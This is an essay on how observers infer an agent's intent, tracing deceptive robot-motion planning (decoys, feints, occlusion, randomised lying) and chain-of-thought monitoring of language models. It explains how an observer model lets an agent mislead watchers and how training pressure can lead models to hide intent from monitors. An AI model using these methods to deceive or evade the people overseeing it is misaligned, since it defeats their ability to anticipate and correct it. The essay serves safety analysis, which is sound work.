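# Readable intent as a safety property: how a model of the observer can serve to inform or to mislead

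## How observers infer intent, and why safety strategies rely on it

Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour so far. Some AI safety strategies rely on it. Engineers want robots whose movements show bystanders where they are going, and developers of language models read the text a model writes while it works, hoping to catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. Both strategies need an agent whose behaviour informs the people watching it. But an agent that can predict what observers will conclude can also use that prediction to mislead them.

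Suppose two bottles stand on a table, one on the left and one on the right, and a person reaches towards them from the middle. For the first few centimetres, a watcher cannot tell which bottle the person will take. When the hand veers right, the watcher becomes fairly sure it will be the bottle on the right. The person could still turn back for the left bottle, but the watcher considers this unlikely because the detour would waste effort, and people expect one another to move efficiently.

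### The assumption of efficiency

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this expectation the principle of rational action, and they developed it to explain how babies make sense of what others do. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) describes it as a "naive theory" that one-year-olds already have. The principle holds that actions serve to bring about some future state, and that an actor brings that state about by the most efficient means its situation allows. An observer who accepts this can use any two of the action, the goal and the situation's constraints (such as walls and distances) to infer the third.

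Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?* describes the classic evidence, an experiment from 1995. Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a barrier between them. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes, one in which the small circle made the same jump and one in which it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, which psychologists read as surprise. Had they tracked only what the movement looked like, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because it was new and the jump was familiar. For a second group, the barrier had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the jump never had a point. These infants looked equally long at both scenes, apparently because inefficient movement had given them no basis for predicting what the circle would do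 next.

Infants can also infer a goal they never see. In a later animation, a large ball followed a small one towards a gap, proved too big to fit through, and went round the obstacles before it left the screen. The detour makes sense if the large ball is chasing the small one, and according to Gergely, one-year-olds infer the chase. Perhaps these inferences take less reasoning than they seem to, and infants simply expect things to follow the shortest free path. Even Gergely and Csibra do not credit infants with ideas about beliefs or desires. The dispute hardly matters for the two bottles, because an observer with only that crude expectation can tell one goal from the other.

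The inference is still fragile. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call it an inverse problem, in which the evidence fits many answers and a further assumption is needed to choose one. Someone who pours water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup or measure the water. Human vision has the same difficulty telling bumps from hollows on a surface, and resolves it by assuming that light comes from above. That is nearly always right outdoors, but it can be wrong under artificial light, and someone could fool the viewer by moving the lamp. The assumption that actors behave efficiently has a similar weakness. Csibra and Gergely say that it yields legitimate conclusions only when the actor's behaviour is close to efficient. Living things mostly meet that condition because they need to save energy, but an actor who benefits from wasted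 motion may not.

People can also guess a goal by remembering what an action led to last time, or by imagining what they would want if they were moving that way themselves. Both methods work well enough with a friend in a kitchen. They are much weaker with an unfamiliar machine, because people have no memory of what a novel action led to, and putting oneself in the actor's place presupposes a similar body and preferences. The assumption that actors pursue their goals efficiently carries over better. Csibra and Gergely cite experiments in which infants apply it to robots and to plain geometric shapes.

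### Legible and predictable motion

The roboticists Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, built this psychology into the software that decides how a robot arm moves. They start from two inferences that an observer makes. Legibility concerns the first, which is inferring the goal after seeing part of a movement. Predictability concerns the second, which is inferring the movement from a known goal, and it is the degree to which behaviour matches what the observer then expects.

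In their notation ξ is a path, S its start, Q the point the hand has reached and G the goal. The watcher's guess about the goal is a function I_L, which takes the path so far and returns a goal. Motion is legible when

I_L(ξ from S to Q) = G

holds while Q is still early in the path, and the earlier it holds, the more legible the motion. The watcher's expectation is a second function, I_P, which takes a goal and returns a whole path. Motion is predictable to the extent that the real path lies close to I_P(G). The principle of rational action then fills in I_P. The robot assumes that the watcher has some measure of cost C in mind, for instance the length of the path, and expects the path from S to G for which C is lowest. Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability as exp(−C[ξ]), so a path becomes exponentially less expected as it becomes more wasteful. For I_L the robot estimates how probable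 each goal is given the path so far, by Bayes' rule, and takes the most probable.

If there is only one bottle on the table, a direct reach is both predictable and legible, because everyone expects it and nobody doubts where it is going. With two bottles close together, the two properties can conflict. A direct reach for the right-hand bottle is still predictable, but for much of its length it could almost as well be a reach for the other one. A hand that first swings out to the right makes its target clear early, but nobody would have predicted its path. Dragan and Srinivasa compare a diary with a note to a friend. The diarist writes from habit and with little effort, as anyone would expect, and the result may be hard for others to read. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) confirmed in experiments with real observers that the two properties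 can contradict each other.

### What it takes to mislead

A robot that plans a legible reach needs an observer model, a representation of how an observer turns evidence into beliefs about the agent's intent. Here the model consists of the cost C and the comparison of goals. The robot also needs some freedom over the evidence, which it has because many paths end at the same bottle. A robot that can judge motion can work out which object the watcher thinks it is reaching for. Dragan and Srinivasa treat generating legible motion as a step beyond this, because the robot can then bring that belief about: "I know how to make you believe I am grasping this". A robot could use the same ability to make the watcher believe it was reaching for one object while it reached for another.

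To mislead an observer, an agent needs a model of the observer, control over the evidence the observer uses, and a reason to mislead. An agent that deliberately makes its intent legible already has the first two. Legibility is therefore dual-use, because the same observer model can raise or lower the chance of a correct inference. Suppose a planner maximises the probability that an observer assigns to the agent's true goal. Only the goal in its objective has to change for it to promote a decoy, a goal the agent does not have. Roboticists noticed this early, and *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) lists deception among the generalisations of its formalism, alongside gestures and assistive teleoperation.

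The claim covers only behaviour that informs or misleads an observer on purpose. It excludes a hand reaching for the only bottle, which is legible without any model of an observer, and a clumsy robot that confuses people by accident. The observer model need not be a piece of code that an engineer can point to. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. If behaviour that sways an observer earns more reward, training will tend to select for it, and whatever the system has learned about that observer may be spread across its parameters.

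The "reason" can likewise exist without a wish or a plan. In a motion planner it is the objective the engineer specified, in an animal it is more offspring, and in a trained model it is reward. The argument requires only that misleading behaviour has an advantage by that measure.

If this is right, a designer cannot remove the danger by keeping agents ignorant of how people interpret them without also giving up deliberately legible behaviour. Safeguards therefore have to address the other two conditions, which are how much of the evidence the agent controls and what it stands to gain.

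### Signs that are hard to fake

Scholars of human conflict had worked through most of this argument by 1970. The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Strategic Interaction* (1969) opens with an essay on "expression games", contests in which one party tries to read another, who knows this and manages what there is to read. Goffman had coined the phrase "strategic interaction" some years earlier, and Jaworski (2019), in *Erving Goffman as Sorcerer's Apprentice*, recounts how he defended the idea at a 1964 conference full of nuclear strategists. Goffman proposed that analysts start with "implacable, ungovernable, dishonest enemies" and work back to friendlier cases. Daniel Ellsberg, then a defence analyst and later the source of the Pentagon Papers, asked why anyone should start there. His question was fair for diplomacy, where treating the other side as an enemy can help make it one. For a safety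 argument, Goffman's starting point seems better, because evidence that holds up against a dishonest enemy will also hold up against a friend.

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined which evidence observers can use to infer intent. Jervis recalls in *How I Got Here* (2020) that the book built on Goffman and the economist Thomas Schelling, and that its title should have included "signaling and deception". Its central distinction is between signals and indices. As Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, signals of intention are easy to send, whereas an index is evidence about future behaviour that is too difficult to fake, or too much a part of what the actor is. A government's promise not to invade is a signal, since an honest government and a dishonest one can make it equally easily. An army's lack of trucks to cross the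 border is closer to an index. Jervis thought actors could manipulate indices too, and much of the book's interest lies in how they do so. An actor who learns which index the other side trusts can concentrate on manipulating that one.

Biologists use the word "index" more narrowly than Jervis does. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, a textbook study aid, separates two mechanisms that his definition combines. Some displays are reliable because they are so taxing that only a strong animal can manage an intense one. An index signal is reliable because the animal's body size, strength or age physically limits the performance, even if the display is no more taxing for weak animals than for strong ones.

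The roar of the red deer stag shows that such a limit can be firm and still leave room for exaggeration. A longer vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, gives a roar lower resonances, and bigger animals generally have longer tracts, so a listener can judge size by ear. *The descended larynx is not uniquely human* (W. Tecumseh Fitch and David Reby, 2001) showed that a stag's larynx sits low in the neck at rest and that the stag pulls it further down as it roars, as far as the breastbone. This makes the stag sound bigger, but the larynx can go no lower. *Anatomical constraints generate honesty* (Reby and Karen McComb, 2003) found that the lowest resonances a stag reached still tracked its weight and age, so when every stag stretches its vocal tract to the limit, listeners can again rank them by size.

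The stretching benefits a stag only because rivals and mates respond to the pitch of the resonances it lowers. In *Animal signals*, the zoologists Krebs and Dawkins (1984) built a general theory around this dependence on listeners. They used "mind-reading" for an animal's ability to guess what another will do next, and argued that it leaves the mind-reader exposed. Senses tuned to a rival's behaviour give the rival "a key with which he can unlock the other's nervous system". They added that manipulation can evolve without mind-reading, though mind-reading probably often comes first. Observers become more exposed as they rely more on a sign, because an animal gains more by distorting a sign that settles fights or matings than one nobody acts on.

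The chapter *Co-operative and competitive signalling* gives Krebs and Dawkins's prediction that conflicting interests lead to arms races and exaggerated signals that take a lot of effort to produce. Shared interests lead instead to "conspiratorial whispers", quiet signals that take little effort and work only because the receiver is glad to listen. A robot arm that bends its path to help a colleague is much closer to a whisper. Its usefulness depends on shared interests, which the movement alone does not prove.

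### Two safety strategies that rely on readable intent

More than 50 million Roomba vacuum cleaners have worked in private homes, and several companies are now building humanoid robots for the same setting. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, argue that limiting the physical risk from such robots is not enough. People must also be able to anticipate what a robot will do, infer its goals, and form accurate expectations of its abilities. For example, a person beside an assistive arm carrying a cup may be unable to tell whether it will hand the cup over or put it down. A mobile robot that slows in a corridor may be giving way, or something may have failed. Pagliarani and colleagues want the robot's motion to explain most of what it is doing, with lights or speech as a supplement. They propose measuring legibility as the probability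 that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal, averaged over the movement with the early moments weighted most heavily.

Pagliarani and colleagues also want a better observer model than an assumed cost function such as path length. Because people's expectations are rarely available as a formula, they suggest learning those expectations, first from demonstrations of how a person would move in the robot's place and then from the moments when people step in to correct it. The resulting estimate favours movements that people would let run without interference. This is a sensible guide to what people find predictable, and Pagliarani and colleagues insist on testing it against fresh data and against what people report. However, a robot with something to hide would want much the same information. People may leave a movement alone because they understand it or because it has wrongly reassured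 them, and a record of interventions is not enough to determine which.

The other strategy is to monitor the reasoning that language models write out. Many current models produce a chain of thought, or visible reasoning, as they work, before they answer or act. A monitor is a person or another model that reads an agent's actions, its visible reasoning or both to detect misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the case for building safety measures on this text, which its subtitle calls "a new and fragile opportunity". The reasoning may show a plan before the model starts to carry it out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as arguably the most significant publicly acknowledged case of unsanctioned activity by AI agents.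 OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring visible reasoning, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity.

Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing. Davies and Bearman break it into a chain of five conditions. The visible reasoning must exist and be necessary for complex work. It must be in language people can read, and it must match the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch the harmful behaviour, and reading the text must improve on watching the actions alone. Every published failure they found breaks at least one of these conditions.

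The first condition plays the same role as the stag's breastbone. If a model cannot solve a hard problem without writing out the steps, the text is partly an index, because a model that left out steps it needed would fail at the task. If the model can do the work internally, the text becomes a signal in Jervis's sense, easy to produce and compatible with almost any intention. So it matters a great deal that, as Davies and Bearman report, the newest frontier models can do more without writing out the steps.

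A language model is well placed to mislead in the other respects too. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, which presumably includes a good deal about what readers find suspicious, and it produces every word the monitor reads. Whether it has a reason to mislead depends largely on optimization pressure, the effect of training that rewards some outputs or reasoning texts over others. Davies and Bearman warn that training that penalises particular content in the visible reasoning pushes a model to hide a bad intention without changing its behaviour. A robot arm under similar pressure would still have to visibly reach one bottle or the other. Written reasoning has no such endpoint, so a misleading passage can remain misleading to the end.

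## A robot arm that hides which bottle it will take

A robot arm can mislead a watcher about which of two bottles it will take only until it visibly reaches one. Being misled matters if the watcher has to act before then, for instance by stepping aside or reaching for the other bottle. Roboticists can calculate how far an arm can mislead a watcher and how much extra movement that takes.

### From a path to a probability

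A planner that takes the watcher into account needs a formula for how probable each goal looks partway through a reach. Dragan and colleagues proposed one in their 2013 paper on legibility and predictability, and Dragan and Srinivasa later gave the full derivation. It begins with Bayes' rule:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, the probability the watcher gives to goal G before the hand moves. With two bottles and nothing else to go on, it is one half for each. The other factor is the probability of the observed movement if the robot were heading for G. To calculate it, Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path from the start S to G and weight each one by how strongly the watcher expects it. The probability is the share of the total weight on paths that begin with the observed movement.

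For the weights they use the predictability score, exp(−C). Since there are infinitely many paths to add up, Dragan and Srinivasa use a standard approximation, in which the combined weight of all the paths between two points is proportional to the weight of the cheapest one. With Q for the hand's present position, the result is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)) × P(G)

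C[S→Q] is the cost of the movement so far. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of reaching G from the hand's present position, and V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of reaching it from the start. The fraction therefore compares the best complete trip that includes the movement so far with the best trip available at the start. It equals 1 if the movement so far has added no extra cost to reaching G, and each unit of extra cost divides it by e, about 2.7. Z rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to 1.

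The cost of the movement so far is the same whichever goal the watcher is considering, so it cancels when Z rescales the results. The remaining term measures how much closer the hand has come to each goal, in cost. A hand that goes straight to Q therefore produces the same probabilities as one that first circles the table three times. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, derived a related result for watchers who lose sight of the robot for part of the movement. Once the robot reappears, the inference no longer depends on the path it took while out of sight. Ignoring the path seems right when the watcher couldn't see it, but wrong after three visible laps of the table, when most people would doubt that the robot was after a bottle at all.

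### The legibility score with a different goal in it

The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(G_true | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. Their planner starts with the most efficient path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. For the right-hand bottle, the path gradually bulges to the right. Animators call this exaggeration, one of Disney's twelve principles of animation. Here it resulted from raising the score, without anyone having programmed it into the robot.

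Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, turned the method to deception, and the longer journal version is *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015). By their definition, a motion is deceptive if it leads the watcher to think that the robot is heading somewhere other than its real target. The planner looks for the path that minimises

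∫ P(G_actual | path up to time t) dt

among paths that still end at the actual goal. If there are only two candidate goals, their probabilities add up to 1 at every moment, so P(G_actual) = 1 − P(G_decoy). Making the actual goal look as improbable as possible is then the same as maximising

∫ P(G_decoy | path up to time t) dt

The deceptive objective is the legibility score with the decoy in place of the true goal and without the weighting f(t). Dragan's thesis calls the strategy "the opposite of legibility". The observer model, cost function and search procedure are unchanged, and planning a deceptive reach for a real arm still took less than a second.

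With three or more bottles, the equivalence no longer holds, because lowering the probability of the true goal does not determine which wrong goal should become more probable. Dragan and colleagues think this gives the deceiver more flexibility to choose the most convincing decoy, though finding it quickly remains a challenge. More bottles also make it harder to reveal the true goal through motion. If the target is the middle one of three, the straight path is already the most legible, because swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring bottle.

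Recent work still builds on these objectives. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), which plans for several observers at once, produces decoy motion by applying the exaggerating method to another goal. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) lets an operator choose any degree of legibility. The system uses diffusion models, which generate motion by gradually refining random noise. Its developers have tested it only on simulated reaching, without human participants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes such systems as ranging from ambiguous to distinct motion, which would exclude decoys.

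Dragan and colleagues point out that a robot can also use the observer model to compute how deceptive its planned paths are, and so avoid misleading people by accident.

### What a detour costs

A small example shows what the formula implies. Let the cost be path length, put the hand at (0, 0) and the bottles at (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and let the right-hand bottle at (3, 4) be the true goal. Each bottle is 5 units away, and the watcher starts with no preference between them. Suppose the hand passes through the point (2.5, 2). From there it is √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.06 units from the right-hand bottle and √(5.5² + 2²) ≈ 5.85 units from the left-hand one. The priors and the costs from the start are equal, so they drop out:

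P(right) = exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−5.85)) ≈ 0.98

The hand has travelled 3.20 units to reach this point, so the complete path is 5.26 units long, about 5% longer than the straight one. Reflecting the waypoint to (−2.5, 2) swaps the two remaining distances and lowers the probability of the true goal to 0.02. The hand must then cross to the right-hand bottle, so the complete path is 9.05 units long, about 81% longer than the straight one. The table adds three other paths to the right-hand bottle, each made of straight segments through the point shown.

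| Point on the way | Probability of the true goal at that point | Total length | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 2) | 0.98 | 5.26 | 5% |
| (1.5, 2), on the straight path | 0.92 | 5.00 | none |
| (0, 2) | 0.50 | 5.61 | 12% |
| (−0.7, 1) | 0.27 | 5.98 | 20% |
| (−2.5, 2) | 0.02 | 9.05 | 81% |

The exact probabilities depend on the units. If the scene were half the size, the legible detour would give 0.87 instead of 0.98, because every difference in cost would be halved. Dragan and Srinivasa regard this as sensible because, when the goals are near, the robot could still change its target easily, so it has to exaggerate more to be equally convincing.

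Dragan and colleagues state the asymmetry as a rule for two goals: the easier it is to be legible, the more extra energy it takes to deceive. If the hand goes all the way to the decoy before crossing to the target, its path is longer than a direct reach by the distance between the bottles. In the example, the bottles are 6 units apart, so the path is 120% longer. If they were 1 unit apart but just as far from the hand, it would be 20% longer. A straight reach also does least to distinguish bottles that are close together, so deception takes the least extra energy when the watcher most needs help telling which bottle the arm will take.

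This gives some protection to anyone who can judge the movement as a whole. A robot with little energy or time to spare cannot often take an 81% detour, and an engineer who reviews a log of completed paths could pick such detours out. A person who has to act at the halfway point gets no protection, because the deceptive path is identical to a legible reach for the left-hand bottle as far as (−2.5, 2), and all the wasted movement comes later. A robot that only has to keep the watcher from guessing correctly can also use shorter detours. Going up the middle as far as (0, 2) adds 12% to the path length and leaves the watcher at even odds, while a small feint through (−0.7, 1) adds 20% and makes the wrong bottle seem clearly more likely.

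The watcher may not see the wasted motion. When Nikolaidis and colleagues planned legible motion past an obstacle that blocked the view, the planner exaggerated the path where it was visible and kept it nearly direct behind the obstacle. A deceptive planner could use the same observer model to move the arm toward the decoy while it is visible and turn it back while it is hidden. The watcher's position also matters. A swing to the right that is obvious from across the table is barely visible from beside the robot, and a path designed for someone at the side is less clear to a watcher who can see everything.

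### How people would do it

Before writing down any objective, Dragan and colleagues asked people how they would make a robot deceive. In their first study, six novices and a senior animation designer drew paths for an on-screen disc that could communicate only by moving. For each of eleven layouts, which varied the position, distance and number of goals, they first drew the path they would normally expect. All the novices drew a straight line, which supports the idea that people expect efficient motion, at least from a disc.

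Then the novices drew deceptive paths. In 67% of cases they exaggerated the motion towards the wrong goal, often going over the top of it and sometimes circling it, which some of them called hovering. In another 7% the path went to the wrong goal without exaggeration and then on to the right one. In 14% it switched back and forth, appearing to head for one goal and then the other, and in about 5% it stayed ambiguous for as long as possible. Dragan and colleagues matched these to categories from Whaley's 1982 theory of deception, in which decoying offers a false alternative, dazzling confuses, and masking conceals anything that would reveal the truth. *Extending Research on Deception in Sport* draws a similar distinction between giving an opponent misleading information and withholding the cues the opponent needs, which researchers call disguise.

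Each strategy corresponds to an objective that a planner can optimise. Exaggeration maximises the probability of the decoy, as above. For switching, the designer specifies a schedule σ(t), which determines the goal that the motion should suggest at each moment, and the planner maximises

∫ P(σ(t) | path up to time t) dt

In the version that Dragan and colleagues used, the schedule changed every quarter of the movement, starting with the wrong goal. The ambiguous strategy minimises

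∫ |P(G_actual | path up to time t) − P(G_other | path up to time t)| dt

which sends the disc up the middle until it commits at the end. On the model's own terms it is easy to see why exaggeration was so popular. An ambiguous path can only hold the probability of the true goal near one half, and a switching path reveals the true goal for part of the time. An exaggerated path pushes that probability as low as it will go throughout, so the watcher is "confidently wrong".

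People also used tricks that these objectives do not cover. The animator first moved the disc sideways until it lined up with the wrong goal, then headed for it and turned away at the last moment. The planner cannot produce such sharp turns because its search procedure favours smooth paths. Most participants wanted the disc to dart to its real goal at the end, before anyone could react, but some thought a fast movement looked deliberate and preferred a slow one that looked undecided.

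### Whether watchers fall for it

For the second study, Dragan and colleagues recruited 240 people online and kept the 234 who passed an attention check. Each saw one video of the disc, cut off near the beginning, in the middle or near the end of its path, then guessed the goal and rated their confidence. The disc followed a straight path, a novice's hovering path, the animator's path or one computed by exaggeration. All three deceptive paths misled people significantly more than the straight one did. The computed path did about as well overall as the animator's, although the test for equivalence was only marginal. People saw through it sooner, and by the last cut-off 65% of those who saw it guessed the goal correctly. The novice's hovering path kept people guessing wrong for longest, by using a cue that the formula for the computed path ignores.

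The third study compared the three computed strategies, using 313 people and six cut-off points in the videos. Exaggeration misled people most, as the model had predicted, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model's predictions for those last two were less accurate. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were unsure, as they should have been, but a surprising number were very confident that the disc was "clearly" heading for one goal when it was moving straight up the middle. This counts against treating a watcher's confidence as a sign that motion is legible. With the switching path, some people judged by the last movement they saw and others by the side where the disc had spent more time, so where the video stopped may have affected the result.

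The fourth study used a robot arm with seven joints, which can move in many more ways than a disc. The 120 participants, recruited online, saw either a direct reach for one of two bottles or a deceptive one, again cut off at one of three points. The deceptive reach misled people significantly more. Several who guessed wrong described almost exactly the reasoning in the observer model. One said the first movement to the left "seemed like an inefficient motion" for an arm reaching for the bottle on the other side. When the arm began to turn towards its real target, some participants took the turn for an adjustment to its angle or grip. A few people guessed correctly from the start, but because of mistaken ideas about how the arm worked.

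In the fifth study, six people reached for real objects while a motion-capture system recorded their arms. Three exaggerated their movement towards the wrong object and changed course just before reaching it, much as the robot had done. Another first lined up a hand with the wrong object, and another relied mainly on the torso. The sixth moved normally towards the wrong object because they thought an opponent in a game would find exaggeration suspicious.

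The online watchers had nothing at stake and little practice, so people with more of both might do better. *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer* reports that football moves such as the step-over, a feint with the foot, often led observers to predict the wrong direction. Skilled observers judged these moves more accurately than less skilled ones, but both groups made many more errors than on normal moves.

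### Whether watchers notice that it was a trick

People can protect themselves next time if they realise that the robot misled them on purpose. The sixth study tested this with a game in which twelve participants tried to guess which of two bottles the robot would take and grab it first. In two practice rounds, the robot reached directly, once for each bottle. In the third round, the experimenters shifted the bottles slightly and the robot used a deceptive reach.

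Afterwards, seven of the twelve thought the robot had deceived them intentionally and five did not. Of those five, two believed a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three attributed it to how the arm was built, saying for example that it had to stretch in that direction. Participants rated the robot significantly less trustworthy than before, and a better adversary. They also found it more engaging, though that change was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One person who thought the deception was intentional trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rule. Others said they trusted it less now that they knew what it could do, even though it had played fair.

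Twelve people are too few to estimate how often such a trick goes unrecognised. No comparison group played the third round against an arm that reached directly, so part of the fall in trust may come from losing. Still, people evidently cannot reliably tell a deliberate decoy from an awkward movement.

They also make the opposite mistake, seeing deception where there is none. In another experiment, described in Dragan's thesis, 18 people worked beside a robot as it picked up cups. In one condition, the robot planned only to reach the cup without hitting anything. This motion was hard to read but wasn't meant to communicate anything, yet one participant said that the robot "tricked me" and another thought it was playing on purpose. The legible motion made the work easier, and participants tended to describe it as natural or even efficient, although it was longer than the direct reach. People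 seem to judge efficiency partly by whether they guessed the robot's goal correctly. If so, they will be poor at noticing the extra movement that the worked example relies on to expose a deceiver.

### When exaggeration stops working

If a modest swing makes a reach clearer, a planner that looks only at the legibility score will go on swinging. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, proved that in some scenes it never has a reason to stop. Their planner measured cost by squared velocity instead of path length:

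C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

With two bottles and this cost function, moving the hand further in the direction from the wrong bottle to the right one always raises the probability of the right one, though by less and less, so the best path lies infinitely far away. If the cost is path length instead, the difference between the hand's remaining distances to the two bottles can't exceed the distance between the bottles. This limits the probability in the worked example to just under 0.998, and the hand gains nothing by going further once it reaches that limit.

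Real people do not become ever more certain as a robot's arm swings ever further out. They start to think that it is malfunctioning, or that it is after neither bottle. The formula leaves no room for either thought. It divides all the probability among the goals on its list, and the waste that would alarm a person has cancelled out. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a limit on the total cost of the path:

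C[ξ] ≤ β

The paths that satisfy the constraint form a "trust region", so called because the observer model is reliable only there. A small β keeps the motion close to the direct reach, and a large β allows wide swings.

To find a good limit, they computed the direct path for a disc heading to one of two goals, plus six paths with limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable samples. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the direct one, and the average score was highest at 40.

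Dragan and Srinivasa had expected the score to fall again beyond that point, but it did not fall significantly. The individual responses to the widest swings showed that people had either guessed near the beginning or waited until the end, so the score might have missed confusion in the middle. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence was higher at 40 than on the direct path or at 320, and at 320 people were significantly more inclined to think that the disc was going to neither goal. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, which does not fit the reported t value of 2.43 and is probably a misprint for 0.045.) The evidence for a limit therefore comes from what people believed halfway through the path rather than from how early they could name the goal.

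The value 40 is specific to that scene and cost function, and how to choose the limit for a new situation is an open problem. The right limit probably varies with the kind of body that is moving. In an earlier experiment with 432 people, Dragan and colleagues compared direct and exaggerated reaches by a disc, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Exaggeration helped least for the human, possibly because people have such firm expectations of human movement that a small departure makes them hesitate. HERB's supposedly direct reach matched expectations no better than its exaggerated one. When five more people described the path they expected HERB's arm to take, they gave five different answers. One thought the large hand would have to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. A limit on C keeps a planner away from paths on which the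 observer model fails, but Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that it does not repair the model. The limit also helps little if C does not reflect the watcher's expectations.

### Whether the same failure limits deception

A decoy relies on the same formula, so it should fail in the same way if the robot exaggerates too much. If the hand swings far beyond the left-hand bottle, people should doubt that the robot is reaching for it. None of Dragan and colleagues' studies varied the size of a deceptive exaggeration, so they do not show how much is too much. Their deceptive planner also did not limit how unpredictable the motion could be. It used the method behind the trust region only to keep the arm a safe distance from obstacles.

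Even if the limit were in the same place, it would constrain a deceptive robot less than an honest one. An honest robot fails if its motion confuses the watcher, because the watcher has to infer its actual goal. Under Dragan and colleagues' definition, a deceptive robot only has to prevent that inference, so it succeeds even if the watcher decides that the arm is broken or isn't reaching for either bottle. Confusion protects the watcher only if it leads to a precaution, such as stopping the arm or standing clear until it has finished.

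A competent deceiver also doesn't need to go near the limit. In the worked example, the hand's movement toward (−2.5, 2) fits a clear reach for the left-hand bottle that is only about 5% longer than the shortest one. If watchers tolerate that much exaggeration from an honest robot, they have no grounds for suspicion until the hand turns. By then it may be too late, and some of the people who watched the real arm excused even the turn.

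A designer could still use a cost limit as a safeguard by applying it to every path, with cost measured from start to finish against the robot's real goal. With a limit of 6 in the example, the legible path through (2.5, 2) would pass and the detour through (−2.5, 2), the most convincing decoy, would not. But the limit would also allow the feint through (−0.7, 1), which makes the wrong bottle look nearly three times as likely as the right one, and the path up the middle through (0, 2), which keeps a watcher guessing. A tighter limit would start to make an honest robot less legible, because legibility also depends on some wasted motion. In a seventh study, the exaggerated decoy became less effective when it was used on the same people several times.

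## Hidden destinations and observers who learn

People who notice that a robot always swings towards the wrong bottle can easily beat it by waiting for the swing and picking the other bottle. Dragan and colleagues expected people to work this out, and in their seventh study they gave participants six rounds to do so.

### Six rounds with the same disc

The study recruited 60 people online, and 51 passed an attention check. Each person watched an on-screen disc in six different layouts. The video paused halfway so that the person could guess the goal and rate their confidence, then showed where the disc went. One group saw an exaggerated decoy every time, and another saw the ambiguous path up the middle. A third group saw the decoy in the first round, when they had no reason to expect it. In each later round, they saw either a decoy or a legible path, chosen at random with equal odds.

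In the first round the decoy fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth round the constant decoy had lost much of its effect, and the ambiguous path misled significantly more people than the decoy did. Over all six rounds the two did not differ significantly, which Dragan and colleagues attribute to the small number of people and rounds. The random mixture produced significantly more wrong guesses than either. People kept believing it, apparently because it sometimes indicated the true destination.

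The draw favoured the mixture, though. The disc showed the decoy in rounds 1, 2, 4 and 6, so anyone who trusted every movement was wrong in four of the six rounds. Dragan and colleagues expect the mixture's lead over the ambiguous path to disappear in a much longer series, as people stop trusting the disc.

### Why the robot should lie half the time

The equal odds come from a simple game. The robot either moves legibly or "lies" by showing the decoy. The watcher either believes the movement or bets on the other goal. The winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1.

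| | Robot moves legibly | Robot shows the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher believes the movement | watcher +1, robot −1 | watcher −1, robot +1 |
| Watcher bets on the other goal | watcher −1, robot +1 | watcher +1, robot −1 |

Let p be the share of rounds in which the robot lies. A watcher who always trusts the movement will earn (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p per round on average, and one who always bets against it will earn 2p − 1. A watcher who knows p will pick whichever strategy has a positive payoff, so the robot does best when both payoffs are zero, which happens only at p = ½. The watcher should likewise trust the movement half the time, because a robot facing someone who trusted it more often would do best to always lie. When both sides mix equally, neither can gain by changing, and the watcher is right half the time, as often as a watcher who never looked at the robot.

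Information theory gives another way to measure what the watcher loses. If the two goals are equally likely, learning the true one for certain is worth 1 bit. A watcher who knows the lying rate learns

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits from seeing which goal the movement suggests.

| Lying rate | Correct guesses, at best | Information |
|---|---|---|
| never | 100% | 1 bit |
| one time in ten | 90% | 0.53 bits |
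| one time in four | 75% | 0.19 bits |
| half the time | 50% | none |
| always | 100% | 1 bit |

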